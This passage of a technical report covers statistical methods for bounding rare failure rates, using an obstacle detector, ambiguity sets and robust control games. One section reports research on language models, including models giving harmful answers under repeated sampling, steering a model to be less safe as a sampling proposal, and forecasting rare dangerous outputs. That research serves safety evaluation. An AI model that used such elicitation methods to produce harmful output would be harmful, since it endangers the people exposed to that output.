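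W depends on whether the engineers can prove that the detector never misses an obstacle outside fog. If they can, every nonzero result is 0.002, so W is 0.002 and the limit after 1,000 tests is 0.000155. An ordinary test would need roughly 150,000 obstacles to reach a limit that low. If they can't, W has to cover a possible miss outside fog, which would have a weight of 1.998. The limit from the same 1,000 results is then 0.017, more than a hundred times as high.

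### A way of failing that the test leaves out

The main danger of importance sampling is that the proposal may leave out a way of failing that nobody has thought of. Suppose the detector also misses half of all obstacles in front of a low sun, which make up another one in 1,000 encounters. Its true miss rate is then 0.0006. The team doesn't know this, and puts all 1,000 obstacles in fog to see as many misses as possible. It sees about 100 misses, each with a weight of 0.001. The estimate is 0.0001, and the sample variance is less than half that of the mixed test. With W set to 0.001, the formula gives an upper limit of 0.00013, less than a quarter of the true rate.

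The results show no sign of a problem, and more fog tests would only tighten the limit around the wrong number. Systems with several separate ways of failing are common in structural, energy and aerospace engineering, according to *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025).

Two conditions prevent a false guarantee of this kind. The first is that the proposal's support, the set of cases to which it gives a positive probability, must include every case that can both occur in use and cause a failure. The fog-only test breaks this condition. Since nobody knows all the failures in advance, the safe choice is a proposal that can produce every case that occurs in use.

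The support condition makes the estimate correct on average, but the estimate from a single campaign can still be far too low. If the proposal includes low sun once in a million tests, a campaign of 1,000 tests will almost certainly contain none, and the estimate will again be about 0.0001. The average is correct only because a very rare campaign finds a sun miss, which has a weight of 1,000 and raises the estimate to about 1. The weights must therefore also have a known ceiling, and W in the formula must equal it. Here the ceiling is at least 1,000, which puts the limit above 8. This limit is true but useless, because no probability can exceed 1. A team that used the largest weight it had observed would get the false limit of 0.00013 again.

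Both conditions take f as known. If fog is really twice as common as the engineers assume, every fog miss should count double, and no bound on sampling error will reveal this. (The same goes for differences between a simulator and the road, which a later section takes up.)

### Keeping some ordinary tests

Dietrich and colleagues meet both conditions with a defensive mixture. They draw a share α of the tests from a distribution aimed at suspected failures and the rest from the deployment distribution. Any case is then at least 1−α times as common in testing as in deployment, so no weight can exceed 1/(1−α), which is 2 when α is one half.

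The method checks sets of starting states from which a controlled system is supposed to meet its specification. Engineers often compute such a set from a simplified model, so some of its states may fail on the real system. The method first runs a detailed simulation from selected states and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model, to the passes and failures. It encloses the predicted failure region in a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and assigns the share α of the mixture to that region. It then draws new samples from the mixture and computes the limit. An error in the predicted region loosens the limit but does not invalidate it.

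In the first of their two examples, a car brakes behind another. The starting states were chosen on the assumption that the car could brake at 8 m/s², but the simulated car managed only 3 m/s², so some of them led to a crash. The true failure probability was about 0.00845. The gap between the importance-sampling limit and this value shrank roughly in proportion to 1/n, while the gap for the exact binomial limit from ordinary tests shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. The faster rate can't continue indefinitely, because with a mixture some tests always pass, so the variance never reaches zero and the square-root term eventually dominates.

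The other example is a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables that has to stay within a range of heights. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the importance-sampling limit was 0.0138 and the binomial limit was 0.0143, while the true value was about 0.0137. Getting a binomial limit as close to the true value would take very roughly thirty times as many runs, because it shrinks slowly as runs are added. The importance-sampling limit held even though the predicted region missed some of the failures.

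However, both systems fail often enough, at rates of about 0.8% and 1.4%, for ordinary tests to find plenty of failures. For a threshold of one in a million, the method needs more runs than the three million that the zero-failure bound requires. Since W is greater than 1 in any defensive mixture, the last term of the method's bound alone is more than 8.6/n at 95% confidence. The method therefore needs more than 8.6 million runs, or about 10 million with α = 0.15, even if nothing fails.

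A tighter inequality would reduce this number, but not below three million. If some failures lie in a region that nobody suspects, only the ordinary tests can find them, and it takes about three million of those to rule out a region with a probability of one in a million. Without further knowledge, importance sampling can still measure the probability of known failures precisely, which helps when the true rate is close to the threshold.

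To go further, engineers need to know where failures can't happen. If they can prove that the detector never misses outside fog, and fog accounts for one encounter in 1,000, then 2,995 fog tests without a miss are enough to bound the miss rate at 0.001 in fog and one in a million overall.

### Rare outputs of language models

A language model usually chooses each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution, so it can refuse the same prompt many times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. When it gave 10,000 randomly sampled answers to each request, 74% of the requests received at least one harmful answer.

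They estimate the probability of a harmful answer with importance sampling. They sample answers from a less safe version of the same model, made by adding a vector to its internal activations, and weight each answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities for it. The estimates generally agreed with those from ordinary sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer answers.

They also found that harmless-looking rewordings could change the probability enormously. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimate went from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015. Ordinary sampling can check the second figure but not the first, because even 10,000 answers with no harmful one among them only give a zero-failure limit of 0.0003. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² could mean that harmful answers are that rare, or that the proposal produced the wrong kind of harmful answer.

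Angell and colleagues can mix the original model into the proposal, as Dietrich and colleagues do, which satisfies the support condition. But Angell and colleagues mix at every token, so the upper bound on an answer's weight grows exponentially with its length. If the two models are mixed equally, the bound is 2 for one token and 2¹⁰⁰ for a hundred. Choosing one of the two models with equal probability for each whole answer would keep the bound at 2.

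Yang and colleagues tested much rarer events. Their proposal is a copy of the model with slightly altered weights, trained to make the event more likely while staying close to the original. Most of their events were simple, such as a particular token appearing in the text, so that they could check the results against precise estimates of the true probability from the model's next-token probabilities. On GPT-2 Small, for events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples were typically enough to get within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of repeated estimates. With the training of the proposal included, the method was over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for events between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. For the rarest events that required three tokens, it was only 11 to 35 times as efficient.

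These are good estimates, but they aren't confidence bounds. Yang and colleagues monitor how evenly the weights are spread during training, but warn that the weights may look stable even when the proposal misses an important group of outputs. They could rule this out in their experiments only because they already knew the answers.

Another approach is to estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. The tester defines a series of increasingly severe events, estimates the probability of reaching each from the one before, and multiplies these probabilities. Six stages with a probability of one tenth each give one in a million. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, use this method to estimate the probability of extremely long or repetitive answers, with as few as 200 evaluations and no access to the model's internals. Their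 estimates apply only to an artificial distribution of prompts that they construct from random numbers, and they caution against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

Stages help only if a gradual path leads to the failure. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related method that makes small changes to an output and favours versions with higher scores. Yang and colleagues gave this method somewhat more computation than their own, but it found no examples of events rarer than about one in 100,000.

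### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

All these methods must produce a failure to measure it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict failures that no test has produced. They give each test prompt a score based on its elicitation probability, the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be small but measurable even for a prompt that has never led to a failure, so it is more informative than a pass.

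They extrapolate the highest elicitation probability among n prompts. For each prompt with elicitation probability p, they compute the score ψ = −ln(−ln p). They take the ten highest scores in the test and plot each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. Extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest values, suggests that these points often lie close to a straight line, so they fit a line and extend it. From 1,000 test prompts, for example, they can estimate the score that one prompt in 100,000 should exceed.

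They tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast the highest probability of the unwanted behaviour among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. In most experiments, the unwanted behaviour was one specific harmful sentence, because calculating its probability takes little computation. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true highest probability 72% of the time, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to all the test prompts.

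The results were better in a smaller experiment that sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. The average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same method on real user prompts marked as toxic, where the unwanted behaviour was a response starting with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. They explain the errors by separating the effect of noise in the highest test scores from the effect of two assumptions, that the plotted points continue in a straight line far beyond the test and that the test contains the kinds of prompt that cause the worst failures in use. If one prompt in a hundred million makes a model likely to comply with a dangerous request, a test of a million prompts will probably not include one, but ten billion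 prompts in use will include about a hundred.

Their remedy is to train the model so that its riskiest prompts fall closer to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. The training makes the extrapolation more accurate on the kinds of prompt it used, but the forecast still has no stated error rate.

A confidence bound keeps its stated error rate as long as the tests are independent and come from the right distribution. An extrapolation also depends on the tail keeping its assumed shape beyond the test data, which the test can't confirm. Jones and colleagues give no uncertainty estimates for their forecasts and checked the forecasts only up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test. A confidence interval for the fitted line would reflect only the noise in the ten highest scores, so it would be just as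 narrow if the true curve bent upwards beyond them.

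## What does it mean to be safe under every distribution in a set?

To check a distributionally robust specification, an engineer has to find the distribution in the ambiguity set under which the component fails most often.

Let F be the set of conditions in which the component fails, and Q(F) the probability that a distribution Q gives to those conditions. The worst-case failure probability over an ambiguity set 𝒫 is

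sup Q(F), over all Q in 𝒫

where sup stands for the largest value, or the value that the distributions approach if none of them reaches it. The specification requires this number to be at most q. The component doesn't change, so F is fixed and only the mix of conditions varies.

This calculation is half of distributionally robust optimization, where the full problem is to choose the decision whose worst case is best. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey the field in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* and trace it to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a seller should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (Yang, 2017) applies the same idea to systems that a controller must keep safe over time, which the next section covers.

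### Making bad outcomes more likely

Many ambiguity sets are balls around a reference distribution, and the worst-case failure probability depends heavily on how the engineer measures distance from that distribution. In the formulas below, p is the failure probability under the reference distribution, and no worst case can exceed 1.

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Failure is one such event, so within a radius ε its probability can rise by at most ε. A distribution that moves a share ε of the probability from safe conditions to failing ones reaches this limit, so the worst case is

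p + ε

For the detector in the running example, with p = 0.003 and a permitted miss rate of 0.01, the radius can be at most 0.007. If 1% of encounters in use are of a kind the team never tested, and the detector misses all of them, its miss rate is about 0.013, above the permitted rate. For the aircraft target of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, the radius would have to be below 10⁻⁹, and nobody could show that two distributions of flying conditions are that close.

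A different kind of set limits ratios instead of differences. It contains every distribution in which no outcome is more than Γ times as likely as under the reference. The failing outcomes together can then become at most Γ times as likely, so the worst case is

Γp

and the detector passes for any Γ up to 3.3. This set suits rare failures, because the added risk shrinks with p. But it contains no distribution with a condition that the reference leaves out, since the ratio for such a condition is infinite.

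The chi-square divergence of Q from the reference P is the average, under P, of (ratio − 1)², where the ratio is how many times as likely an outcome is under Q as under P. To find the worst case, suppose that Q raises the failure probability from p to b. The smallest divergence that achieves this comes from multiplying the probabilities of all failing outcomes by the same factor, b/p, and those of all safe outcomes by (1−b)/(1−p). The divergence is then

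p(b/p − 1)² + (1−p)((1−b)/(1−p) − 1)² = (b−p)² / (p(1−p))

Setting this equal to the radius r and solving for b gives the worst case:

p + √( r·p(1−p) )

The same argument works for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but it leaves an equation that has no closed solution. With the function kl from the Chernoff bound, the worst case is the largest b that satisfies

kl(b, p) ≤ r

Swapping the two arguments gives a different ball, whose worst case is the largest b with kl(p, b) ≤ r. Kuhn and colleagues call this ball the likelihood ambiguity set, because it contains exactly the distributions that make the test data likely enough when the ball is centered on that data and the number of possible outcomes is finite.

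To see how far these sets differ, suppose that 10% of test encounters took place in fog, 30% of encounters in use will, and nothing else changes. Suppose also that the miss rate under the test distribution is exactly 0.003. The miss rate in use is then 0.009 if every miss happens in fog, and lower otherwise. The table gives the smallest set of each kind that includes this change, and the worst-case miss rate over that set.

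| Ambiguity set | Size needed | Worst-case miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded ratio | Γ = 3 | 0.009 |
| Chi-square | r = 0.44 | 0.039 |
| Kullback–Leibler | r = 0.15 | 0.069 |
| Likelihood | r = 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Total variation | ε = 0.20 | 0.20 |

Only the first set approves the detector. The other four limit the total change, and the worst-case distribution concentrates all of it on the few outcomes that fail. In the chi-square ball, for instance, misses become 13 times as likely, although fog becomes only three times as likely. The gap widens as failures get rarer. With a reference probability of one in a million and a radius of 0.1, the worst-case probability is about 0.0003 in the chi-square ball and 0.012 in the Kullback–Leibler ball. An engineer who knows that no condition will become more than three times as common should therefore use that limit directly rather than convert it into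 one of the other distances.

### Moving safe cases into the failure region

None of these sets accounts for how close a safe test came to failing, so a detector that barely recognised 50 obstacles gets the same worst case as one that recognised them easily. A set based on the Wasserstein distance does account for it. If we picture each distribution as a pile of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it moves. The engineer has to define the distance between two conditions.

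Suppose the detector misses an obstacle exactly when fog density is 0.8 or above, on a scale from 0 for clear air to 1 for the thickest fog. In a test of 1,000 obstacles, three were in fog that thick. Four more were at densities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, and the other 993 were at 0.3 or below.

The reference distribution gives each test a probability of 0.001. To make the failure probability as large as possible, the worst distribution moves the nearest safe tests into the failure region first, because they are the cheapest. The four nearest are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 away, so moving them costs

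0.001 × (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.4) = 0.001

With a radius of 0.001, this uses the whole budget. The worst-case failure probability is 0.007 (7 in 1,000), and the detector passes. If the budget ran out halfway through a test, only part of that test's probability would move to the failure region. If every safe test were at a distance of 1 from the failure region, the worst case would be p + ε, as for total variation.

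A second formula gives an upper limit on the same worst case without sorting the tests. Let dᵢ be the distance from test i to the failure region, which is zero for a test that failed. For any λ of zero or more,

worst case ≤ λε + (1/n) Σ max(0, 1 − λdᵢ)

In the example, λ = 2.5 gives 0.0025 + (3 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25)/1,000 = 0.007, the exact answer. Other values of λ give looser limits that are still correct. The limit also stays correct if the distances are underestimated, which helps because the exact distance to the nearest failure is usually unknown for a neural network. *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, 2015) shows that an ordinary linear program can solve the problem when the failure region has flat sides.

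If a graded score changes by at most L per unit of distance, its average can rise by at most L times the radius. A pass/fail result has no such L, because it jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of the failure region. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an extreme case in which all the probability sits at a safe point and failures begin immediately next to it. The true failure probability is 0, but any positive radius gives a worst-case probability of 1. The problem is milder for a detector with many tests just inside the safe region, but its worst case still rises steeply with the radius. The steep rise is a reasonable warning if the distance measures something physical, like fog density. If the distance measures changes in pixel values, the rise may only reflect that tiny, artificial changes to an image can fool most neural networks.

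The ordinary Wasserstein distance limits the average movement, so a few tests can move a long way. The ∞-Wasserstein distance instead limits how far any part of the probability can move. With a radius of 0.15 on the fog scale, exactly the tests within 0.15 of the failure region count as failures. In the example, this gives a failure rate of 4 in 1,000.

### Knowing only the mean and variance

An engineer may know too little to choose a reference distribution. In Yang's example, only the range, mean and variance of a disturbance can be estimated reliably. The ambiguity set then contains every distribution with those values.

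Suppose that a car needs to detect an obstacle while it is still more than 40 metres away. The detector first recognises obstacles at an average distance of 70 metres, with a standard deviation of 10 metres, so a late detection is at least three standard deviations below the mean. If detection distances followed a Gaussian distribution, the probability of this would be 0.00135. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality gives the limit for any distribution with the same mean and variance. The probability of being at least k standard deviations from the mean on a chosen side is at most

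1 / (1 + k²)

which is 0.1 for k = 3, or 74 times the Gaussian figure.

To prove this limit, let Z be the number of standard deviations by which the detection distance falls short of the mean, so Z has mean 0 and variance 1. For any u ≥ 0, the quantity (Z + u)² averages 1 + u², and it is at least (k + u)² whenever Z is at least k. The probability that Z is at least k is therefore at most (1 + u²)/(k + u)², which is smallest when u = 1/k. No better limit exists, because one distribution with the required mean and standard deviation reaches it. In that distribution, the detector recognises 10% of obstacles at exactly 40 metres and the other 90% at 73.3 metres.

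It is also an odd way for a detector to behave. Kuhn and colleagues criticize sets based on moments such as the mean and variance in general, because very different distributions share the same moments, so the set always includes some that a large data set would rule out. More tests give more precise estimates of the mean and variance, but they don't reduce the 0.1. Such a set is also impractical when the limit on failure probability is low. A limit of 0.01 requires a margin of almost 10 standard deviations, compared with 2.3 for a Gaussian, and a limit of one in 10,000 requires 100.

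### When a confidence bound is a worst case

So far we have assumed that the reference distribution is known exactly. In practice we usually estimate it from a finite test, and an ambiguity set can cover the resulting sampling error if its radius is large enough. For pass/fail results, this leads back to the bounds computed from failure counts.

The Chernoff limit is the largest p for which kl(p̂, p) ≤ ln(1/δ)/n. This is also the definition of the worst case over a likelihood ambiguity set around the test results, with radius

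r = ln(1/δ) / n

The two methods therefore give the same number. For 3 misses in 1,000 at 95% confidence, the radius is 0.0030 and the worst case is 0.0094. Swapping the arguments of kl with the same radius gives a lower worst case, 0.0081, but the Chernoff inequality doesn't support it as a 95% limit.

The chi-square ball leads to a variance-aware bound. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, consider a ball whose radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n. With r = 2ρ/n, where ρ sets the confidence level, the worst-case average of any bounded score is

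sample average + √( 2ρVₙ / n )

provided that the scores vary enough. (They include a factor of ½ in the divergence, so they write the radius as ρ/n.) The derivation is the same as for pass/fail results, with the sample variance Vₙ in place of p(1−p). The condition on the variance ensures that the worst distribution doesn't have to give any test a negative probability. If it fails, the expression is still an upper limit on the worst case. For pass/fail results, the condition means only that the worst case is at most 1.

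With ρ = ln(2/δ), the square root is the first margin term in Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein bound. The bound also has a second term that the chi-square ball doesn't produce. For 3 misses in 1,000, the worst case over the ball is 0.0077 and the full bound is 0.0163. The 0.0077 happens to match the Clopper–Pearson limit, but only for this number of misses. For 1 miss in 1,000, the ball gives 0.0037 and Clopper–Pearson gives 0.0047. A detector with a true miss rate just above 0.0037 misses at most one of 1,000 obstacles in about 12% of tests, so the ball alone doesn't give 95% confidence. Duchi and Namkoong's guarantee adds a term proportional to ρ/n for this reason.

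They intended the ball for training instead. A team that wants a detector whose loss has a low average and low variance could add a variance term to the training objective, but the result is generally hard to minimize. The worst-case average loss over the ball is almost the same quantity, and it is convex whenever the original loss is, so standard methods can find its minimum. In their classification experiments, training this way improved performance on rare classes and slightly reduced it on common ones.

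The chi-square divergence also reproduces two approximate limits from earlier in the report. The largest failure probability in a chi-square ball of radius 1.645²/n is exactly the normal-approximation limit, which is 0.0058 for the detector. Swapping the two distributions in the divergence gives exactly the Wilson limit, 0.0075.

A set that reproduces a confidence bound covers only sampling error. The likelihood set that gives the Chernoff limit has a radius of 0.0030. To include the change in fog from the table, the set needed a radius of 0.12, about 39 times as large. The Chernoff limit can accurately be called "distributionally robust", but it does not cover that change in fog.

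### No failures in the test

The chi-square ball gives no useful bound when the test has no misses. With p̂ = 0, the worst case is 0 + √(r × 0) = 0, whatever the radius. Duchi and Namkoong's ball contains only distributions over the observed samples, so it can change the probability of an observed result but can't add one that never occurred. The Kullback–Leibler ball with kl(b, p̂) has the same limitation.

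The likelihood set does allow unseen outcomes. When p̂ is 0, kl(0, b) is −ln(1−b), so the worst case is the b that solves

−ln(1−b) = ln(1/δ) / n

The solution is b = 1 − δ^(1/n), which is the zero-failure bound.

The worst case depends on how the engineer implements the set. Kuhn and colleagues note that researchers often work with restricted sets, which contain only distributions over the outcomes in the reference distribution. A program that computes the worst case by reweighting test results uses a restricted set. With a likelihood set, it would give the usual limit if the detector missed at least once in the test, but would wrongly report a worst-case miss probability of zero if the detector never missed.

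The limit also depends on the radius. Kuhn and colleagues describe empirical likelihood, a method that derives the radius from how the likelihood behaves as n grows. For a one-sided 95% limit, this radius is about 1.35/n, less than half of the 3.00/n in the Chernoff bound. It gives a limit of 0.0068 for 3 misses in 1,000 tests and 0.00135 for no misses. But a detector with a true miss rate just above 0.00135 has no misses in 1,000 tests about 26% of the time. With so few failures, n is too small for the approximation to hold.

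### A ball that contains the true distribution

The likelihood set works here because a pass/fail test has only two outcomes. Covering the distribution of conditions such as light, fog and distance is harder because they vary continuously. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn point out that a Kullback–Leibler ball around the test data then cannot contain the true distribution. Every distribution in the ball gives positive probability to individual test points, which a continuous distribution never does. Total variation has a similar problem, since the distance between a finite set of points and a continuous distribution is always 1.

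A Wasserstein ball can contain the true distribution, because moving probability from a test point to the conditions around it costs little. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn set the radius with an inequality by Fournier and Guillin. If m numbers describe each condition, and extreme values are rare enough, then for any radius ε up to 1

P(the true distribution is more than ε away) ≤ c₁ exp(−c₂ n ε^max(m,2))

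where c₁ and c₂ don't depend on n. (The case m = 2 needs a slightly different formula.) Setting the right side equal to δ gives

ε = ( ln(c₁/δ) / (c₂n) )^(1/max(m,2))

With this radius, the ball contains the true distribution with probability at least 1−δ, and whenever it does, the true failure probability is at most the worst-case failure probability over the ball.

The guarantee holds for every failure region at once, so a team could test twenty detectors on the same 1,000 encounters, choose the one with the lowest worst case, and still rely on its limit. An ordinary 95% bound is not reliable after such a choice, because the choice favours detectors that had few misses by chance. For a short list, the team can get a tighter limit that remains valid by computing each Clopper–Pearson limit with δ/20 in place of δ. For a detector with 3 misses in 1,000, this raises the limit from 0.0077 to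 about 0.012.

Covering sampling error with a Wasserstein radius gives a much looser bound, even in one dimension. In the fog example, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which gives a band around a whole distribution, shows with 95% confidence that the true distribution is within 0.043 of the test data. A budget of 0.043 is enough to move the four nearest safe tests and at least 52 others into the failure region, since none is more than 0.8 away from it. The worst-case failure probability is therefore at least 0.059, nearly eight times the Clopper–Pearson limit. This method would need about 1.8 million tests to show that the earlier radius of 0.001 covers sampling error.

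### Why more dimensions need more data

When the data has m dimensions and m is greater than two, the radius shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/m), where n is the number of tests. Halving it requires 2^m times as many tests, which is 8 times as many in three dimensions and 1,024 times as many in ten. This is because a fixed number of points gets sparser as dimensions are added. A hundred points can cover a line from 0 to 1 at intervals of 0.01, but covering a cube at the same intervals takes a million. Sparser points leave wider gaps, and probability has to be moved across them. Kuhn and colleagues describe this rate as essentially the best possible, so a better proof wouldn't remove the problem.

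The constants also make the radius large. *Comparing structured ambiguity sets for stochastic optimization* (Chaouach, Oomen and Boskos, 2023) gives an explicit formula for it. If three numbers between 0 and 1 describe the conditions, the radius is about 1.75 after 1,000 tests at 95% confidence. Opposite corners of the cube of possible conditions are only 1.73 apart, so the ball contains every distribution of conditions. The worst-case failure probability is then 1 for any detector that can fail at all. Reducing the radius to 0.001 would take about 5 trillion tests.

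Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give three reasons why their radius is too cautious in practice. The constants make the ball larger than the confidence level requires. The worst case over the ball can still be a correct limit when the true distribution is outside it. The formula for the radius also doesn't use the test results, which could show that a smaller radius is enough. They recommend choosing the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation, in which the engineer repeatedly resamples or splits the data and checks which radius would have worked. This is sensible for an investment portfolio, one of their applications, but for a safety specification it means that the theorem that justified the ball no longer applies. If failures are rare, the resampled data will also contain hardly any to check against.

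### Smaller radii from more structure

Later results avoid the slow rate by using more information about the problem. Chaouach and colleagues assume that the conditions fall into independent groups. They give each group its own movement budget, which produces a smaller set whose size depends on the largest group instead of the total number of dimensions. With twelve numbers in four independent groups of three, halving the radius takes 8 times as many tests instead of 4,096 times as many.

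They tried this on a group of drones, computing the lowest probability that at least one drone reaches a target. In 30 repetitions with 18 samples each, the structured set usually gave a probability above the required minimum, while the ordinary ball rarely did. The method combines the samples of each group in every possible way, so 18 samples and four groups produce 104,976 artificial samples, which increases the computation. It also requires the groups to be independent, so fog and low light, for example, would have to be in the same group if they tend to occur together.

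A different approach gives up on containing the whole distribution and bounds only the loss that matters. For a model that makes a linear prediction, the loss depends on the conditions through a single number. Kuhn and colleagues report that the radius can then shrink in proportion to 1/√n in any dimension. They also describe proofs that achieve this rate for more general losses, by comparing the worst case with the sample average plus a measure of how much the loss varies. These proofs use Taylor approximations, so they fit a smoothly changing score better than a pass/fail result with a sudden jump. (How small a set can be while still giving a valid bound is a question for the section on conservatism.)

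If the team reduces each test to one score, the problem is one-dimensional from the start. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of finding a limit that a new score will stay below with a given probability. Conformal prediction sets the limit from past scores, using a higher-ranked score than the target alone would suggest. For example, to cover 99% of future scores with 95% confidence, an exact binomial calculation chooses the fifth-highest of 1,000 scores instead of roughly the tenth. The Wasserstein method keeps the original rank and adds a fixed margin to the score.

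Both methods can guarantee the same coverage, but for sampling error alone the conformal correction is easier to justify because it needs no knowledge of the distribution, while the Wasserstein margin depends on properties that the team doesn't know. However, the conformal limit can be much too high when the largest scores are far apart, which a well-chosen Wasserstein margin may avoid. The Wasserstein limit also covers the other distributions in the ball.

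A team can also combine the two remedies. Cherenson, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Safety Under Arbitrary Uncertainties*, use an ∞-Wasserstein ball around a model of the disturbances, and a confidence bound to account for sampling error. They simulate many runs from the model and measure how far each stays from danger. If changing the disturbances by one unit can reduce this margin by at most L, a change within the ball's radius can reduce it by at most L times the radius. They therefore count every run with a margin no larger than this as a failure, and compute an upper confidence limit on the probability of such a run. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, because the runs only have to estimate one probability.

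The same method works for the detector if the ball is centred on the true test distribution instead of the 1,000 results. With a radius of 0.15 on the fog scale, 4 tests count as failures, and the Clopper–Pearson limit for 4 in 1,000 is 0.0091, so the detector passes. A radius of 0.25 raises the count to 5 and the limit to 0.0105, so the detector fails. The right radius depends on how much thicker the fog will be in use, which the tests don't measure. Cherenson and colleagues assume that the radius is known, and suggest treating it as a tuning parameter when it isn't. A later section covers how to choose a radius for distribution shift.

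## How is a controller kept safe when the disturbance distribution is uncertain?

The ambiguity sets in the previous section covered a single test result. A controller acts many times in one run, and each action affects the state in which it takes the next. Between actions, the system also receives a disturbance, a random input that the controller can't set, such as a gust of wind, a slippery patch of road or an error in a learned detector's output. Engineers usually have to estimate the distribution of these disturbances from data, and a controller that is safe under the estimate may be unsafe under the true distribution.

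In robust control, engineers assume only that each disturbance lies in a known range and plan for the worst value, which is often too cautious. In stochastic control, they assume one distribution is exactly right. In Yang's method, which lies between the two, they plan for the worst distribution in an ambiguity set.

### A game between the controller and an adversary

At time t the system is in state xₜ, the controller chooses an action uₜ, and a disturbance wₜ arrives. A known function f gives the next state, xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ). A run of T steps is safe if the state stays in a chosen set A throughout.

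Yang adds a fictitious adversary who tries to make the run unsafe. At each step the adversary sees the state and the controller's action, then picks the distribution of the next disturbance from the ambiguity set 𝒫. It can't pick the disturbance itself. The controller acts first, so it doesn't know which distribution the adversary will pick.

Let vₜ(x) be the probability of staying safe from time t onwards, starting in state x, when both sides play as well as they can. At the end of the run, v_T(x) is 1 inside A and 0 outside. For earlier times, the computation runs backwards:

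vₜ(x) = max over u of inf over μ in 𝒫 of E_μ[ vₜ₊₁(f(x, u, w)) ] for x in A, and 0 outside A

Here inf denotes the smallest value, as sup denotes the largest. The robust safe set contains every starting state with v₀(x) ≥ 1−q, where q is the permitted failure probability for the whole run. Yang proves that, under mild technical conditions, a controller that uses only the current state and time, and never chooses at random, can do as well as any other.

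### Two steps on a small example

Suppose a car has two safe states, far from the car ahead and close to it, and a collision is outside the safe set. In each step, the estimated probabilities are 0.97 for no disturbance, 0.02 for the car ahead braking and 0.01 for a tyre slip. The ambiguity set is a total variation ball with a radius of 0.01, so the adversary can move up to 0.01 of probability from one outcome to another.

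When the car is far, it becomes close if the car ahead brakes and otherwise stays far. When it is close, the controller can brake hard or gently. With hard braking, the car becomes far if nothing happens, stays close if the car ahead brakes, and collides if the tyres slip. With gentle braking, it collides if the car ahead brakes and otherwise stays close.

With one step left, a far car can't collide, so its value is 1. If a close car brakes hard, the adversary raises the probability of a slip to 0.02, so the value is 0.98. If it brakes gently, the car ahead may brake, and the adversary raises the probability of that to 0.03, so the value is 0.97. The controller therefore brakes hard, and the value of the close state is 0.98.

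These values feed the calculation with two steps left:

- far: 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.98 = 0.9994
- close, braking hard: 0.96 × 1 + 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.9796
- close, braking gently: 0.97 × 0.98 = 0.9506

If the specification requires a safety probability of 0.99 over two steps, the robust safe set contains only the far state.

### Doubt about the mean and the variance

Yang's own ambiguity set assumes that engineers know the range of the disturbance and have estimates of its mean m and variance σ². Two parameters express how far they doubt these estimates. The set contains every distribution over the range for which

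- the mean is within b of m, and
- the average of (w−m)² is at most cσ², where c is at least 1.

With b = 0 and c = 1, the engineers trust the estimated mean completely and treat the estimated variance as an upper limit.

For a single step, increasing c can raise the worst-case probability much more than increasing b. Suppose that the state leaves the safe set if the disturbance is at least three standard deviations above its estimated mean, and ignore the limit on the disturbance's range. With b = 0 and c = 1, the worst-case probability is 0.1, as in the Chebyshev example. Doubling c raises it to 0.18. If c stays at 1, setting b to a fifth of a standard deviation raises it only to 0.109, and no value of b can raise it above 0.111.

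Over many steps, b matters much more, because the adversary can push in the same direction every time. Yang tested the method on a simulated cooling system that must keep a temperature between 19 and 22 °C for 90 minutes and can switch on or off every five minutes. With the paper's parameters, one step with the cooling on lowers a temperature of 21 °C by about 0.18 °C. An adversary with b = 0.1 can cancel more than half of that drop.

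The computed safety probability fell as either b or c grew. A larger b also narrowed the range of starting temperatures from which the system had any chance of staying safe, while a larger c left that range unchanged. According to Yang, this is because b allows the worst-case distribution to shift, whereas c only scales it.

### Making each step computable

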